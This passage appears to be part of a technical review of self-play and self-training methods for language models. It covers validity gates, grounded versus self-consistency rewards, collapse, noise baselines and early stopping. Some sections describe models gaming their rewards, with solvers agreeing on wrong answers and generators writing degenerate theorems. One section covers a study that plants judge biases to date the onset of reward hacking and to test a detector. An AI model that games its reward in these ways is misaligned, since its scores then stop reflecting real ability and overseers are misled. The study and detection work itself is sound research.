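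The shared version of R-Zero also did worse than the one with separate models, peaking after the first iteration and producing less accurate labels throughout. In STRETCH, however, shared weights did better than separate ones on both base models. One difference is that STRETCH periodically retrains the model on its successful tasks and solutions. When Yu, Lee and Feng removed this step, accuracy fell from 63.6% to 44.7%, and the model stopped writing in the required format by epoch 4. This retraining may protect a shared model from the drift seen in the other two loops, but nobody has tested it there.

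### Adding a little human data

R-Few, which adds a small set of human-written questions and answers to R-Zero's loop, ended with higher scores than R-Zero. But its solver also trained on the human examples, so the gain doesn't show that the generated tasks got better.

An experimenter could test the questions written by R-Few's generator the way Dineen and colleagues tested their question sets, by removing those with wrong answers and training a fresh solver on the rest without any human data. If that solver beat one trained on R-Zero's questions, the human examples would have improved the generator as well as the solver.

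## Separating the task filter from the reward in self-play on code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a Python interpreter both to validate the model's puzzles and to check the solver's answers. Its results can't show which job matters more, because the interpreter did both throughout. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to turn each job on or off separately.

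### Three switches

Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what a Python program prints. One model plays both roles under different prompts. The generator writes a program and an input, and claims an output for them. The solver makes 16 attempts to predict the output. The experiment varies three parts of this loop:

| Part of the loop | Grounded setting | Other setting |
|---|---|---|
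| Data gate | Admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice | Admits any response the loop can parse |
| Solver's reward | 1 if the answer matches the interpreter's output, otherwise 0 | The share of the 16 attempts that give the same answer |
| Generator's reward | 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against the interpreter's output | 1 minus the solver's success rate, measured against the output the generator claimed |

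This isn't a freezing ablation. Both roles keep learning in every run, and each switch replaces the source of a signal.

The second solver reward is a self-consistency reward, which scores each attempt by the share of attempts that gave the same answer. Suppose a program prints 7, but ten of sixteen attempts answer 8 and the other six answer 7. The grounded reward gives 0 to each 8 and 1 to each 7. The self-consistency reward gives 10/16, or 0.625, to each 8 and 6/16, or 0.375, to each 7. After GRPO rescales these scores, the advantages are the same as under a majority vote.

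In *Absolute Zero*, the generator earns nothing for a puzzle that every attempt gets wrong. Pu and colleagues' published formula for the generator's reward has no such rule, so an impossible puzzle earns the maximum of 1. If the generator's reward is calculated from its own claimed outputs, it can also earn 1 by claiming a false output for an easy program. The gate doesn't check these claims, but the solver's reward doesn't use them.

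It is easy to write a Python program with more than one correct output. A program that prints a set of words, for example, may list them in a different order each time it runs. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. An expression in this language can fail by dividing by zero, but otherwise it gives the same output whenever the inputs are the same. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) always gives 7 when x is 3 and y is 4.

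### The seven runs

The Python column gives accuracy on held-out output prediction, where the untrained model scores about 0.14. The last column gives accuracy on 150 expressions in the artificial language, where the untrained model scores about 0.53.

| Gate | Generator's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
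| On | Own claims | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claims | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claims | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Three switches allow eight combinations. The missing one has the gate on, a generator rewarded against its own claims and a grounded solver.

In Python, all three gated runs learned and all four ungated runs collapsed. If the gate made no difference, the chance that the three successful runs would be exactly the gated ones is 1 in 35. The gated runs also improved at predicting inputs and writing code, while the ungated runs collapsed on both. This is fairly convincing evidence that the gate has an effect in Python, even though Pu and colleagues report no repeat runs.

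In the artificial language, by contrast, the solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate, and only the self-consistency solvers collapsed.

### How the gate and the reward interact

The four runs with a grounded generator form a complete comparison in the artificial language:

| | Grounded solver | Self-consistency solver |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on | 0.61 | 0.63 |
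| Gate off | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Value of the gate | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The gate is worth 0.14 more when the solver has no access to the right answers. The overlap formula from the Skill Self-Play runs describes the same interaction. Removing the gate costs 0.11, replacing the grounded reward costs −0.02 (a slight gain), and doing both costs 0.23, so the overlap is

0.11 − 0.02 − 0.23 = −0.14.

The overlap was positive in Skill Self-Play but is negative here, so the gate and the grounded reward can partly replace each other. This makes sense if both protect the solver from tasks without a right answer. The gate keeps such tasks out. If one gets in, a grounded reward gives every attempt 0 and the solver learns nothing from it, whereas a self-consistency reward still trains the solver to agree on an answer.

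However, the interaction is less certain than it looks in the table. An accuracy near 0.5 on 150 items has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 150), or about 0.04. The interaction's standard error is twice that, about 0.08, so the interaction of 0.14 is less than two standard errors from zero. The error would be somewhat smaller if all the runs were tested on the same 150 expressions, but this calculation also leaves out any variation between training runs, which would make it larger.

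The missing run would help estimate the interaction. When the generator is rewarded against its own claims, the gate adds 0.42 for a self-consistency solver. If the missing run had finished at about 0.61, like the other gated runs, the gate would add only 0.03 for a grounded solver, and the interaction would be much larger than 0.14.

The Python scores can't settle the matter. The gate raises the score by 0.71 with a grounded solver and by 0.67 with a self-consistency solver, but only because both ungated runs fell to almost zero, so their final scores don't show which had the worse problem.

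### Agreement without correctness

Pu and colleagues track the collapse with a form of the internal-external gap, the self-consistency reward minus accuracy on the same answers. Without the gate, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps in both Python runs with a self-consistency solver. A gap of 1 means that all the attempts agree and all are wrong.

A healthy solver's gap tends to be somewhat below zero, though. Suppose ten of 16 attempts give the right answer and the other six each give a different wrong one. Each right attempt earns 10/16 and each wrong one earns 1/16, so the average reward is 0.41. Subtracting the accuracy of 0.625 gives a gap of −0.21.

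In general, if each answer has a share sₖ of the attempts, the average reward is Σsₖ². When the right answer is the most common one, with share s, this sum can't exceed s × Σsₖ, which equals s, so the gap on that task is zero or negative. A task can have a positive gap only if its most common answer is wrong, and no gap can exceed 1. An average gap of 0.16 therefore means that the solver's most common answer is wrong on at least 16% of the training tasks.

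Pu and colleagues report a gap of 0.16 late in training with the gate fully on, though elsewhere they describe the gap in gated runs as near zero. The solver was evidently learning from a fair number of wrong answers and still improving, as Wilson and colleagues found with majority votes.

The ungated solvers with a grounded reward must have failed in some other way, since they were not rewarded for agreement. Pu and colleagues attribute the failure to programs whose outputs vary from run to run, which they say filled the pool and made the reward uninformative. This explains why a solver would stop improving, but it is less clear why the solver would fall from 0.14 to below 0.01, when near-random verdicts only stalled the search agent.

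Shared weights may partly explain the collapse, because training the generator to write broken programs also changes the solver. Alternatively, the interpreter may have returned the same error or empty output for many failed programs, so one fixed reply would have earned the grounded reward on all of them. Reading a sample of the collapsed solver's answers would probably show which explanation is right.

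### Why a better-informed generator sped up the collapse

Of the two ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the one with the grounded generator collapsed in fewer steps. This is surprising because only that generator had access to the interpreter's outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the *Grounded Proposer Paradox*. They attribute it to the grounded generator concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, on which the solver's attempts converge most easily. The interpreter's outputs don't enter the solver's reward, so grounding the generator makes the solver's attempts agree more often without making them more accurate.

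This explanation doesn't fit well with the gated run that used the same two rewards. The gate admitted only clean programs, so false agreement should have been easiest in that run, but it reached 0.67. Pu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing the gate activates the paradox, but then clean programs can't be the whole cause. They also write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with the explanation.

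The reward formula doesn't obviously favour clean programs either. If a program prints something different each time, every attempt to predict its output fails, and a grounded generator earns the full reward of 1.

In the artificial language, the order was reversed. The ungated run with the grounded generator ended at 0.38, and the one without it ended at 0.18. The difference is about four standard errors on the 150-item test, although it too comes from one run of each kind. The claim is about how fast the runs collapse, and these are final scores. But neither run had reached zero, so if the grounded run had collapsed faster, it should have ended lower.

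The evidence for the paradox therefore comes from two Python curves. A direct test would fix the tasks in advance, training one self-consistency solver on clean programs and another on a mix of clean and ambiguous ones. If clean programs speed up false agreement, the first solver's gap should widen sooner.

### Leaks in the gate

Pu and colleagues also tried gates between fully on and fully off. A program that ran properly always got in, and one that failed the check got in with probability ε, the *leak rate*. They tested seven leak rates, always with a self-consistency solver and a generator rewarded against its own claims. These are the late-training averages that they state, with a dash where they give only a plotted curve:

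| Leak rate | Gap on training tasks | In-domain accuracy | Mixed test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.674 | 0.619 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.668 | – |
| 20% | – | 0.651 | – |
| 40% | – | 0.004 | 0.329 |
| 70% | – | – | 0.305 |

In-domain accuracy measures output prediction, the task the loop trains on, while the mixed average also includes other kinds of problems. At a leak rate of 40%, the solver could no longer predict outputs at all, yet its mixed average was slightly above the 0.313 it had before training. If output prediction made up a third of the mixture, the other problems would still average 0.49. Anyone watching only the mixed average would have missed the collapse and seen just a small decline at a leak rate of 70%.

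Pu and colleagues describe two thresholds. The gap jumps at a leak rate of about 5%, and validation accuracy collapses at a leak rate somewhere between 20% and 40%. The first threshold could be lower, because 5% is the smallest leak rate they tried.

The leak rate is not the share of bad programs in the pool. It multiplies the odds that an admitted program is a failed one:

odds in the pool = ε × odds among the generator's programs.

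If half of the generator's programs fail and the filter lets 5% of those through, failed programs make up about 5% of the pool. If 90% fail, the same leak rate raises their share to 31%. A generator that writes more and more broken programs can therefore contaminate the pool even if the leak rate stays the same.

This also allows a less worrying explanation of the jump in the gap. A failed program has no right answer, so the solver's accuracy on it presumably counts as zero. If the solver's attempts all agree, the program has a gap of 1 however capable the solver is. For such programs to raise the average from 0.16 to 0.44, they would have to make up about a third of the pool. A 5% leak would produce that share if about 91% of the generator's programs failed. The gap would then have risen mainly because some tasks were unanswerable, which would explain why validation accuracy hardly moved.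 Measuring the gap on only the valid tasks would show how much of the jump reflects a change in the solver.

Pu and colleagues compare the sweep with a theorem about training on noisy rewards. The theorem uses *Youden's index*, the share of good items that a checker accepts minus the share of bad items it accepts. For this gate, the index equals 1 − ε. According to the theorem, training on fixed tasks should do harm only when the index is below zero, but the loop collapsed at an index of 0.6. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since bad tasks also change the generator that writes later tasks. That may be right, but the theorem concerns a noisy version of the true reward, and a self-consistency reward isn't one, so the comparison may not tell us much about feedback.

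### A leak that came later

To test whether a leak from the start does damage only because early training is fragile, Pu and colleagues trained with the gate fully on for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. In-domain accuracy kept pace with the strict run through step 400. At step 450 it was 0.420, against 0.674 for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 0.481, against 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate doesn't help even after training has settled.

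Oddly, the same leak did almost no harm when it was present from the beginning, and that run averaged 0.668 late in training. A later leak might be worse if the generator's failure rate had risen by then, since more failed programs would get through. But the drop came about 250 steps after the change and had partly reversed 50 steps later, so it could just as well be a bad stretch in one run. A late average would also hide a similar dip in the run that leaked from the start.

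Other experiments give conflicting estimates of how much two runs might differ. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), three repeats of reinforcement learning on code with 7B models had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.0 points, so a drop of 25 points would be far larger than the usual variation. In *Why2Speak* (2026), however, three runs with the same reward gave effects of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 on a measure of the model's behaviour, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards under study. A self-play loop could easily be less repeatable than ordinary training, because a small early difference changes the tasks that come later.

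Pu and colleagues' main claim is about stability, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists among the claims that a single seed can't support. The main effect in Python at least appears across several configurations, but the delayed leak and the generator paradox each depend on comparing one run with another.

### How far the two claims hold

Without a strict gate, both solvers with grounded rewards avoided collapse in the artificial language, where each program has at most one output, but a grounded reward was not enough in Python, where a program can have several. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability with every reward they tried, and that no reward is enough without one. The second conclusion is too broad because it depends on the environment. Pu and colleagues acknowledge the artificial-language result and argue, reasonably, that the language itself serves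 as the gate because its expressions can't have ambiguous outputs.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues repeat a stronger claim, that collapse is the default when either the gate or the grounding of the reward fails. The Python runs contradict this, since a self-consistency reward with a strict gate reached 0.67.

The first half of the conclusion should also be limited to runs of the length tested. In the majority-vote experiments, people had written the problems and the answers were known, so a validity gate would have had little to remove, yet training still collapsed. Pu and colleagues' solver saw at most 5,600 tasks (eight per step for up to 700 steps), with 16 answers each. On the DAPO problems, accuracy under live votes began to fall only after at least 6,400 problems with 32 answers each. The gated runs may therefore have stopped before the same failure could appear.

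The gate may also have protected the solver by limiting its supply of new tasks. Late in training with a strict gate, only about 0.7% of the generator's programs entered the pool. The generator wrote 128 candidates per step, so the pool gained about one new task per step and the solver mostly repeated old ones. In He and colleagues' experiments, vote training never collapsed on a small fixed set of problems, and the limited supply of new tasks may have helped here in the same way.

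The small supply also explains why learning slowed. In the fully grounded run with the gate, the solver improved quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then hardly at all. Loosening the gate didn't help. The share of programs entering the pool stayed flat for leaks up to 20%. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage to the limits on task difficulty and suggest better curricula or occasional outside tasks instead.

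In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) more directly challenge the idea that a gate is enough. For five rounds, they had code models write programs, filtered the programs, and fine-tuned each model on those that passed. One filter accepted only code that compiled. By the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this filter had raised the share of training programs that ran from 33.4% to 89.8%. The model's score on HumanEval+, a programming test, still fell from 37.2% to 9.8%; without a filter, it fell to 4.3%. All four models ended below their starting scores on this test, whichever filter they used.

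The comparison with self-play is loose, because this loop has no reward. The model imitates whatever passes the filter, and a program can compile while solving the wrong problem. Pu and colleagues' gate checks that the output the solver must predict exists and doesn't change, which their task requires. A compile check leaves out most of what a programming task requires, which suggests that a gate's usefulness depends on the property it checks.

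Song and colleagues also tested filters based on the model's own scores, which they expected to weaken as the model changed. They prove that filtering has no effect if the model gives every program it is likely to write the same chance of acceptance. In one run with a self-scoring filter, acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. But this kind of filter gave the best final HumanEval+ result on three of the four models, so a fixed outside check wasn't always better.

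### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A task can pass every validity check and still be useless. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in theorem proving. The solver, a seven-billion-parameter model, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks each step. The goal is to prove as many of 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. For each target not yet proved, the generator writes an easier, related theorem for practice. The solver attempts every theorem eight times, and its reward depends on whether Lean accepts the proof.

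A third role, the *guide*, scores the practice theorems. It is a frozen copy of the original model, with a little extra training so that its replies follow the right format. It rates relevance to the target from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy as 0 or 1. The guide's score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. The generator's reward is this score multiplied by 1 minus the solver's success rate, and it is zero for theorems that nobody proves or that are among the easiest 30%.

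Suppose a practice theorem has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundancy, and the solver proves it on two of eight attempts. The guide's score is 6, and the generator's reward is 6 × 0.75, or 4.5, before rescaling. If the generator joins several unrelated alternatives with "or", the complexity rises to 3 and the reward drops to zero, however hard the theorem is.

A poor rating from the guide only makes the generator less likely to write similar theorems. The solver can still train on a poorly rated theorem if it finds a proof.

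Without the guide, the generator learned to write theorems whose conclusions were strings of alternatives. Eventually more than 80% of its theorems had such a conclusion, compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These theorems gave the solver far more to train on but didn't help it prove more targets. A gate like the one in *Survive or Collapse* would have accepted them all, because each was a well-formed statement and Lean could check its proof.

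The effect on the solver was small. Bailey and colleagues fit a curve to the share of targets proved so far,

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the number of attempts generated, R₀ is the starting share and A is the level the curve approaches. The parameters C_mid and B set when and how quickly it rises. With the guide, A was 67.1%, and without it, 65.5%. When they refitted the main curve to random halves of its data, A varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and dropping the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The difference of 1.6 points is therefore within the uncertainty of the fit. It is better evidence that the guided run was ahead at every point in training, although this is again one run of each kind.

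Without the guide, the method kept most of its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning, whose fitted limit was about 7% lower. Showing the generator an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed both the targets and the guide, the generator wrote plenty of hard theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The solver did better with a frozen generator that could see the targets. It still did worse than with a generator that saw the targets and kept training, with or without the guide, because it soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen generator wrote.

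Even the run with degenerate theorems didn't collapse, probably because Lean never rewarded a wrong proof. Those theorems only slowed progress. The main measure, the share of targets proved so far, can't go down, so it couldn't have shown a collapse. But in the guided run, the share of targets the solver could prove in eight fresh attempts also rose steadily.

The guide also relies on some human judgement. Bailey and colleagues developed its instructions by watching a long trial run, finding flaws in the generated theorems and telling the guide to mark them down. It is therefore unsurprising that the guided generator avoided those flaws. The guide might miss a new one, and they expect harder targets to require a guide that learns.

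The solver's training algorithm could also leave the generator without a reward. With CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver's outputs quickly lost variety, and it proved most theorems on either all eight attempts or none. The generator gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and the final result was no better than CISPO without practice theorems.

### Using both protections

The gate, which checks whether a task is valid, could work together with the guide, which checks whether it is useful. *Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) combines a gate with a grounded reward and a similar focus on a target. It trains Qwen3-8B on practice problems for one hard programming problem at a time. The generator first writes a reference program, then writes a problem statement to fit it. Running the program supplies the answers, so the solver's reward never depends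 on agreement among its own answers.

The gate rejects programs that crash, run too long or always give the same output. The last rule removes problems that a constant answer would solve. The generator also receives a fixed penalty for each rejected problem, to discourage it from writing more of them. Each role trains its own adapter on the same frozen base model, because Yoshiyama and colleagues found that the roles' updates conflicted when they shared an adapter.

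On hard problems from LiveCodeBench, the average success rate over eight submissions rose by 35 percentage points without any check on the target problem. The method didn't work when the original model almost never found a correct solution. The reference program also may not correctly solve its intended problem, and writing the problem statement after the program reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Repeating the experiment with the gate off, and again with a self-consistency reward, would show whether the interaction seen in the artificial language also appears in ordinary programming.

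## Telling drift from noise and deciding when to stop

In many comparisons, training loops differ by only a few points, and a model's score can move that much without any training. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Phantom Gains*. They repeatedly ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same tests as their trained models and counted the problems it seemed to gain or lose the ability to solve. These counts, which they call a *measured null*, show how much change a before-and-after comparison can find from noise alone.

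The simplest comparison has the model answer each problem once before training and once after, always choosing the likeliest token. But when the untrained model was compared with itself this way on 200 problems from MATH, it appeared to gain six correct answers and lose nine. The likeliest token should be the same each time, but results can change slightly depending on how a server groups requests. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

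Xu and colleagues therefore drew 128 answers to each problem and measured the share that were correct. A problem counts as solved at the start if its share is at least 0.5. A solved problem is later counted as lost if its share falls below 0.41, and an unsolved problem is counted as gained if its share rises to at least 0.59. These thresholds are two standard errors either side of 0.5. By this measure, the untrained model gained no problems and lost one.

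The null distribution took almost no extra work to build. People who train several models usually test the untrained model at the start of each run, so they already have repeat measurements of the same model. Xu and colleagues had eleven of these tests on 60 AIME problems. Treating any one as "before" and any other as "after" gives 11 × 10 = 110 comparisons in which no training took place.

### A gain that falls inside the null

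Researchers sometimes measure new ability by taking the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and counting how many the trained model solves at least once. In one comparison of the untrained model with itself, 7 of 25 such problems counted as newly solved. Each had exactly one success, so requiring two seems like an easy way to avoid these false positives.

With that rule, a model trained on its own majority votes gained 1 of 21 unsolved problems, or 4.8%. On problem 26 from AIME 2025, it went from no successes in 128 attempts to two. This gain is about what an untrained model would show, since the 110 comparisons without training averaged 5.8%, or 1.2 problems out of 21.

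This happens because a score of zero is often bad luck. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average. It has a 53% chance of failing all of its first 128 attempts, and a 13% chance of succeeding at least twice in the next 128.

Xu and colleagues solve this by pooling the eleven tests, which gives 1,408 attempts per problem, and comparing the trained model with the pool using Fisher's exact test. Two successes in 128 attempts give a p-value of 0.007 if the pool contains no successes and 0.020 if it contains one. In the main runs, the cutoff was about 0.0095 after adjusting for testing 60 problems at once. The untrained model had solved problem 26 once in one of its tests, so if that test is in the pool, the gain on that problem probably wouldn't pass. A model that learned from a stronger teacher solved the same problem in 33 of 128 attempts, which is too many to explain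 by chance.

### How many gains and losses survive

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues trained models on one shared stream of problems. In most runs, the model learned to imitate filtered answers, which were answers that matched the solver's own majority vote, answers that matched the true one, or correct answers from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Another method used the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning. The table counts the AIME problems on which each model beat the pooled baseline. The last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

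| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Gains among all 60 | Gains among the 22 hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote, three seeds | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 19, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, checked against true ones | +1.8 | 11 | 2 |
| Majority vote as reward | +1.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Stronger teacher, three seeds | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 36, 37, 33 | 10, 11, 8 |
| None | – | 0 | 0 |

Some gains from self-training are therefore real, but most are on problems the model could already solve sometimes. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the teacher's three runs gained five between them and the self-trained models gained two, but this difference is too small to mean much. The runs were also short, with three rounds and about 270 updates, so they can't show what longer self-training would do.

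AIME is too hard to reveal losses in ability, because the untrained model reliably solves only eight of its problems. To look for such losses, Xu and colleagues collected 1,163 MATH problems that the model got right roughly half the time.

| Training | Gained | Lost | Lost by more than 0.234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, checked against true ones | 149 | 106 | 58 |
| Own majority vote | 145 | 88 | 60 |
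| None (median) | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Across 20 comparisons without training, no problem's success rate changed by more than 0.234. More than half of the losses exceed that figure, so they are hard to dismiss as problems hovering around the threshold. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 and 4.0 points in these two runs, despite about a hundred losses in each. Ordinary test sets would show fewer losses, because these problems could easily cross the threshold in either direction.

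The null covers noise from testing but not variation between training runs. On 175 of these problems, majority-vote training with three different seeds lost 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33 problems for each one gained.

A null also needs enough repeats. When Xu and colleagues estimated the 5.8% figure from only four of their eleven tests, the estimate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on the four chosen. They needed nine tests to stay within two points. A freezing ablation with one live run and one frozen run therefore has too few runs to estimate a null.

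### When longer answers look like lost ability

Learning from the stronger teacher seemed to do the most damage on the 1,163 MATH problems. The model failed 177 problems it had solved before training and solved 161 it had previously failed. But it had picked up the teacher's long-winded style and often reached the 2,048-token limit before giving a final answer, which the test counts as wrong.

Accuracy is the share of answers that finish multiplied by the accuracy of the finished ones. Xu and colleagues give the overall accuracy and the accuracy of finished answers, which together imply the share that finished:

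- before training, 0.838 × 0.656 = 0.550;
- after training, 0.646 × 0.845 = 0.546.

By this calculation, about 35% of the final answers hit the limit. Xu and colleagues report that the share rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, but 65.3% can't describe the same answers, since accuracy never fell below 54.6%. The share rose either way, and they leave this model's losses out of their conclusions.

The rise from 0.656 to 0.845 probably overstates the improvement, because the problems whose answers finish are likely to be easier. The AIME runs are better evidence. The same kind of training raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points, even though 36% to 46% of the answers still didn't finish within the limit of 8,192 tokens.

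The same problem may affect other experiments. For example, when training against a frozen confidence scorer collapsed, the solver's answers had also become much longer. Recording how many answers hit the length limit at each checkpoint would show how much of such a collapse comes from the limit.

### Three runs that collapsed into repetition

Xu and colleagues ran the majority-vote reward with three seeds on the AIME stream, and all three solvers ended up repeating themselves until they ran out of tokens. The researchers stopped two of the runs early.

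| Seed | AIME accuracy at the start and after each round | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6%, 20.8%, 6.4%, 19.2% | 4%, 18%, 24%, 76% |
| 1 | 17.6%, 0% | 4%, 100% |
| 2 | 18.3%, 29.5%, 9.0% | 5%, 47%, 96% |

Anyone comparing only the first and last scores for seed 0 would have missed its collapse, because its accuracy was higher at the end than at the start even though three-quarters of its answers never ended.

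The votes didn't give a reliable warning. With seed 0, the share of correct votes on the training problems fell from 77% to 74% and then to 50%. With seed 2, it rose from 78% to 85% just before the update that ruined the solver. Each round's votes come from the solver as it was before that round's update, so the 85% probably described accurately a solver that had just improved to 29.5% on AIME, but it couldn't show what the next update would do.

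Xu and colleagues limit their claim to this configuration, which trained small adapters at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. They didn't vary the learning rate, so they can't say whether the reward or the size of the updates caused the collapse. Their algorithm also lacked GRPO's clipping rule, which limits the size of updates. The same reward worked on easier problems with a shorter token limit, where the solver solved 19 problems it had failed before and failed 9 it had solved. Wrong labels seem unlikely to be the whole cause, since more than three-quarters of the first round's votes were right and one solver collapsed after that round.

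### Planting a bias to date the start of reward hacking

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking began, so there is nothing to check a detector against. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get round this with CHERRL, a training environment in which they choose the judge's bias themselves. One judge scores an answer against a rubric. Another checks only whether the answer contains a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The solver's reward is

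rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using a 27-billion-parameter model for both judges. They tried four biases on each of two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The solver exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. The last column gives the estimates from their detector, which is described below.

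| Dataset | What the biased judge rewards | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words, such as "empower" | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | A three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 | 383 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 | 482 |
| VerInstruct | A warm tone | Not exploited | – | – | – |
| HealthBench | A warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 | 75 |
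| HealthBench | Certain words, such as "feel free" | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 | 86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 | 454 |
| HealthBench | A fixed format | Not exploited | – | – | – |

To find the onset, Wang, Hao and colleagues look for the first step at which two measures are both high: the average gap between the full reward and the rubric score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds for what counts as high. They take the most common result as the onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range.

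A gap of 0.1, their middle threshold, means a fifth of all answers earn the bonus. The onset therefore comes when the shortcut is already common, which may be well after it first appeared. The rule also doesn't check whether the rubric score has stopped rising, although their definition of reward hacking requires this.

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in good and bad answers over the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it is more common in good ones. On both datasets, the higher the odds ratio, the earlier the onset. If the two were unrelated, the chance of seeing this exact order on both datasets would be 1 in 36. A plausible explanation is that training for quality also spreads any feature that good answers happen to share.

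The damage from reward hacking varied widely with the planted bias. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. With the word and tone biases, the score still rose, to 44.4 and 43.2, so reward hacking reduced the solver's improvement without making it worse than before training.

The detector is an agent that searches the training log. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the two judges' separate scores. With the better of the two models tested, four of its six estimates fell within range and the other two were five and six steps early. Claude Code running on the same model missed by 80 steps in total, compared with 11 for the detector. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps, raised no alarm on any of the HealthBench runs.

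However, the detector works on the log of a finished run, comparing early and late answers and then narrowing down the step at which they changed. This test therefore doesn't show whether the detector could raise an alarm in time to save a run. All six runs also contain reward hacking, so they can't give a false-alarm rate. The two combinations that the solver never exploited could be used to measure one.

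The planted biases also leave obvious traces, such as a repeated phrase, but a solver that learns to write more convincing wrong solutions, as Zhou's did, may not leave any that are as easy to count.

### A stopping signal that needs no answers

In the self-play experiments on code, the gap between reward and accuracy jumped at leak rates too low to harm validation accuracy, so it might serve as an early warning. However, measuring the gap requires knowing the true answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal that can be measured without them.

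After each round, they train a small language model with 160 million parameters, the *proxy*, on that round's questions and answers. The proxy then scores text by how badly it predicts it, using the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. The signal for round t is

C_t = average score of round t's text − average score of round t − 1's text,

where both scores come from the proxy trained on round t − 1. If the proxy gives a typical token a probability of 0.50 in the old text and 0.40 in the new, C_t is ln(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. Training stops when C_t has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

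Wang, Li and colleagues call this quantity "learnable information gain", but it measures how unfamiliar the new text is, and unfamiliar text may be useless. If the proxy fits the old text perfectly,

C_t = KL(new ‖ old) + entropy(new) − entropy(old).

The KL term measures how much the text has changed, and the entropy terms measure how varied it is. Suppose a solver spreads its solutions evenly over four methods in one round and uses only one of them in the next. The KL term is ln 4 and the entropy falls by ln 4, so C_t is zero. A low value can mean that nothing has changed or that the solver has lost most of its variety, and either may be a good reason to stop. But a solver that suddenly starts writing nonsense would raise C_t, at least for a round, because the proxy was not trained on such text.

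In a 15-round run of R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base, C_t reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%. Wang, Li and colleagues write that the decline began at round 9, six rounds after the signal, but they also report that accuracy was already down to 38.3% at round 8. The signal still came before the decline, but by fewer than six rounds.

They repeated this with six methods. C_t first dropped below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping by the rule gave an average accuracy of 46.32%, compared with 39.01% after all 15 rounds. Choosing each run's best checkpoint with hindsight would have given 47.15%, so the rule avoided about 90% of the drop in accuracy.

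This also limits how much better *validation stopping* could have done. That method keeps the checkpoint with the best score on a small set of problems with known answers. It can't beat the best checkpoint, so on average it could have gained at most 0.83 points over the rule in these runs. It would also have had trouble finding the peak, because accuracy changed little from round to round. In the R-Zero run, accuracy rose from 41.6% at round 2 to 42.3% at round 3 and 43.0% at round 4, a total of 1.4 points, while a score near 43% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The later decline would have been much easier to see.

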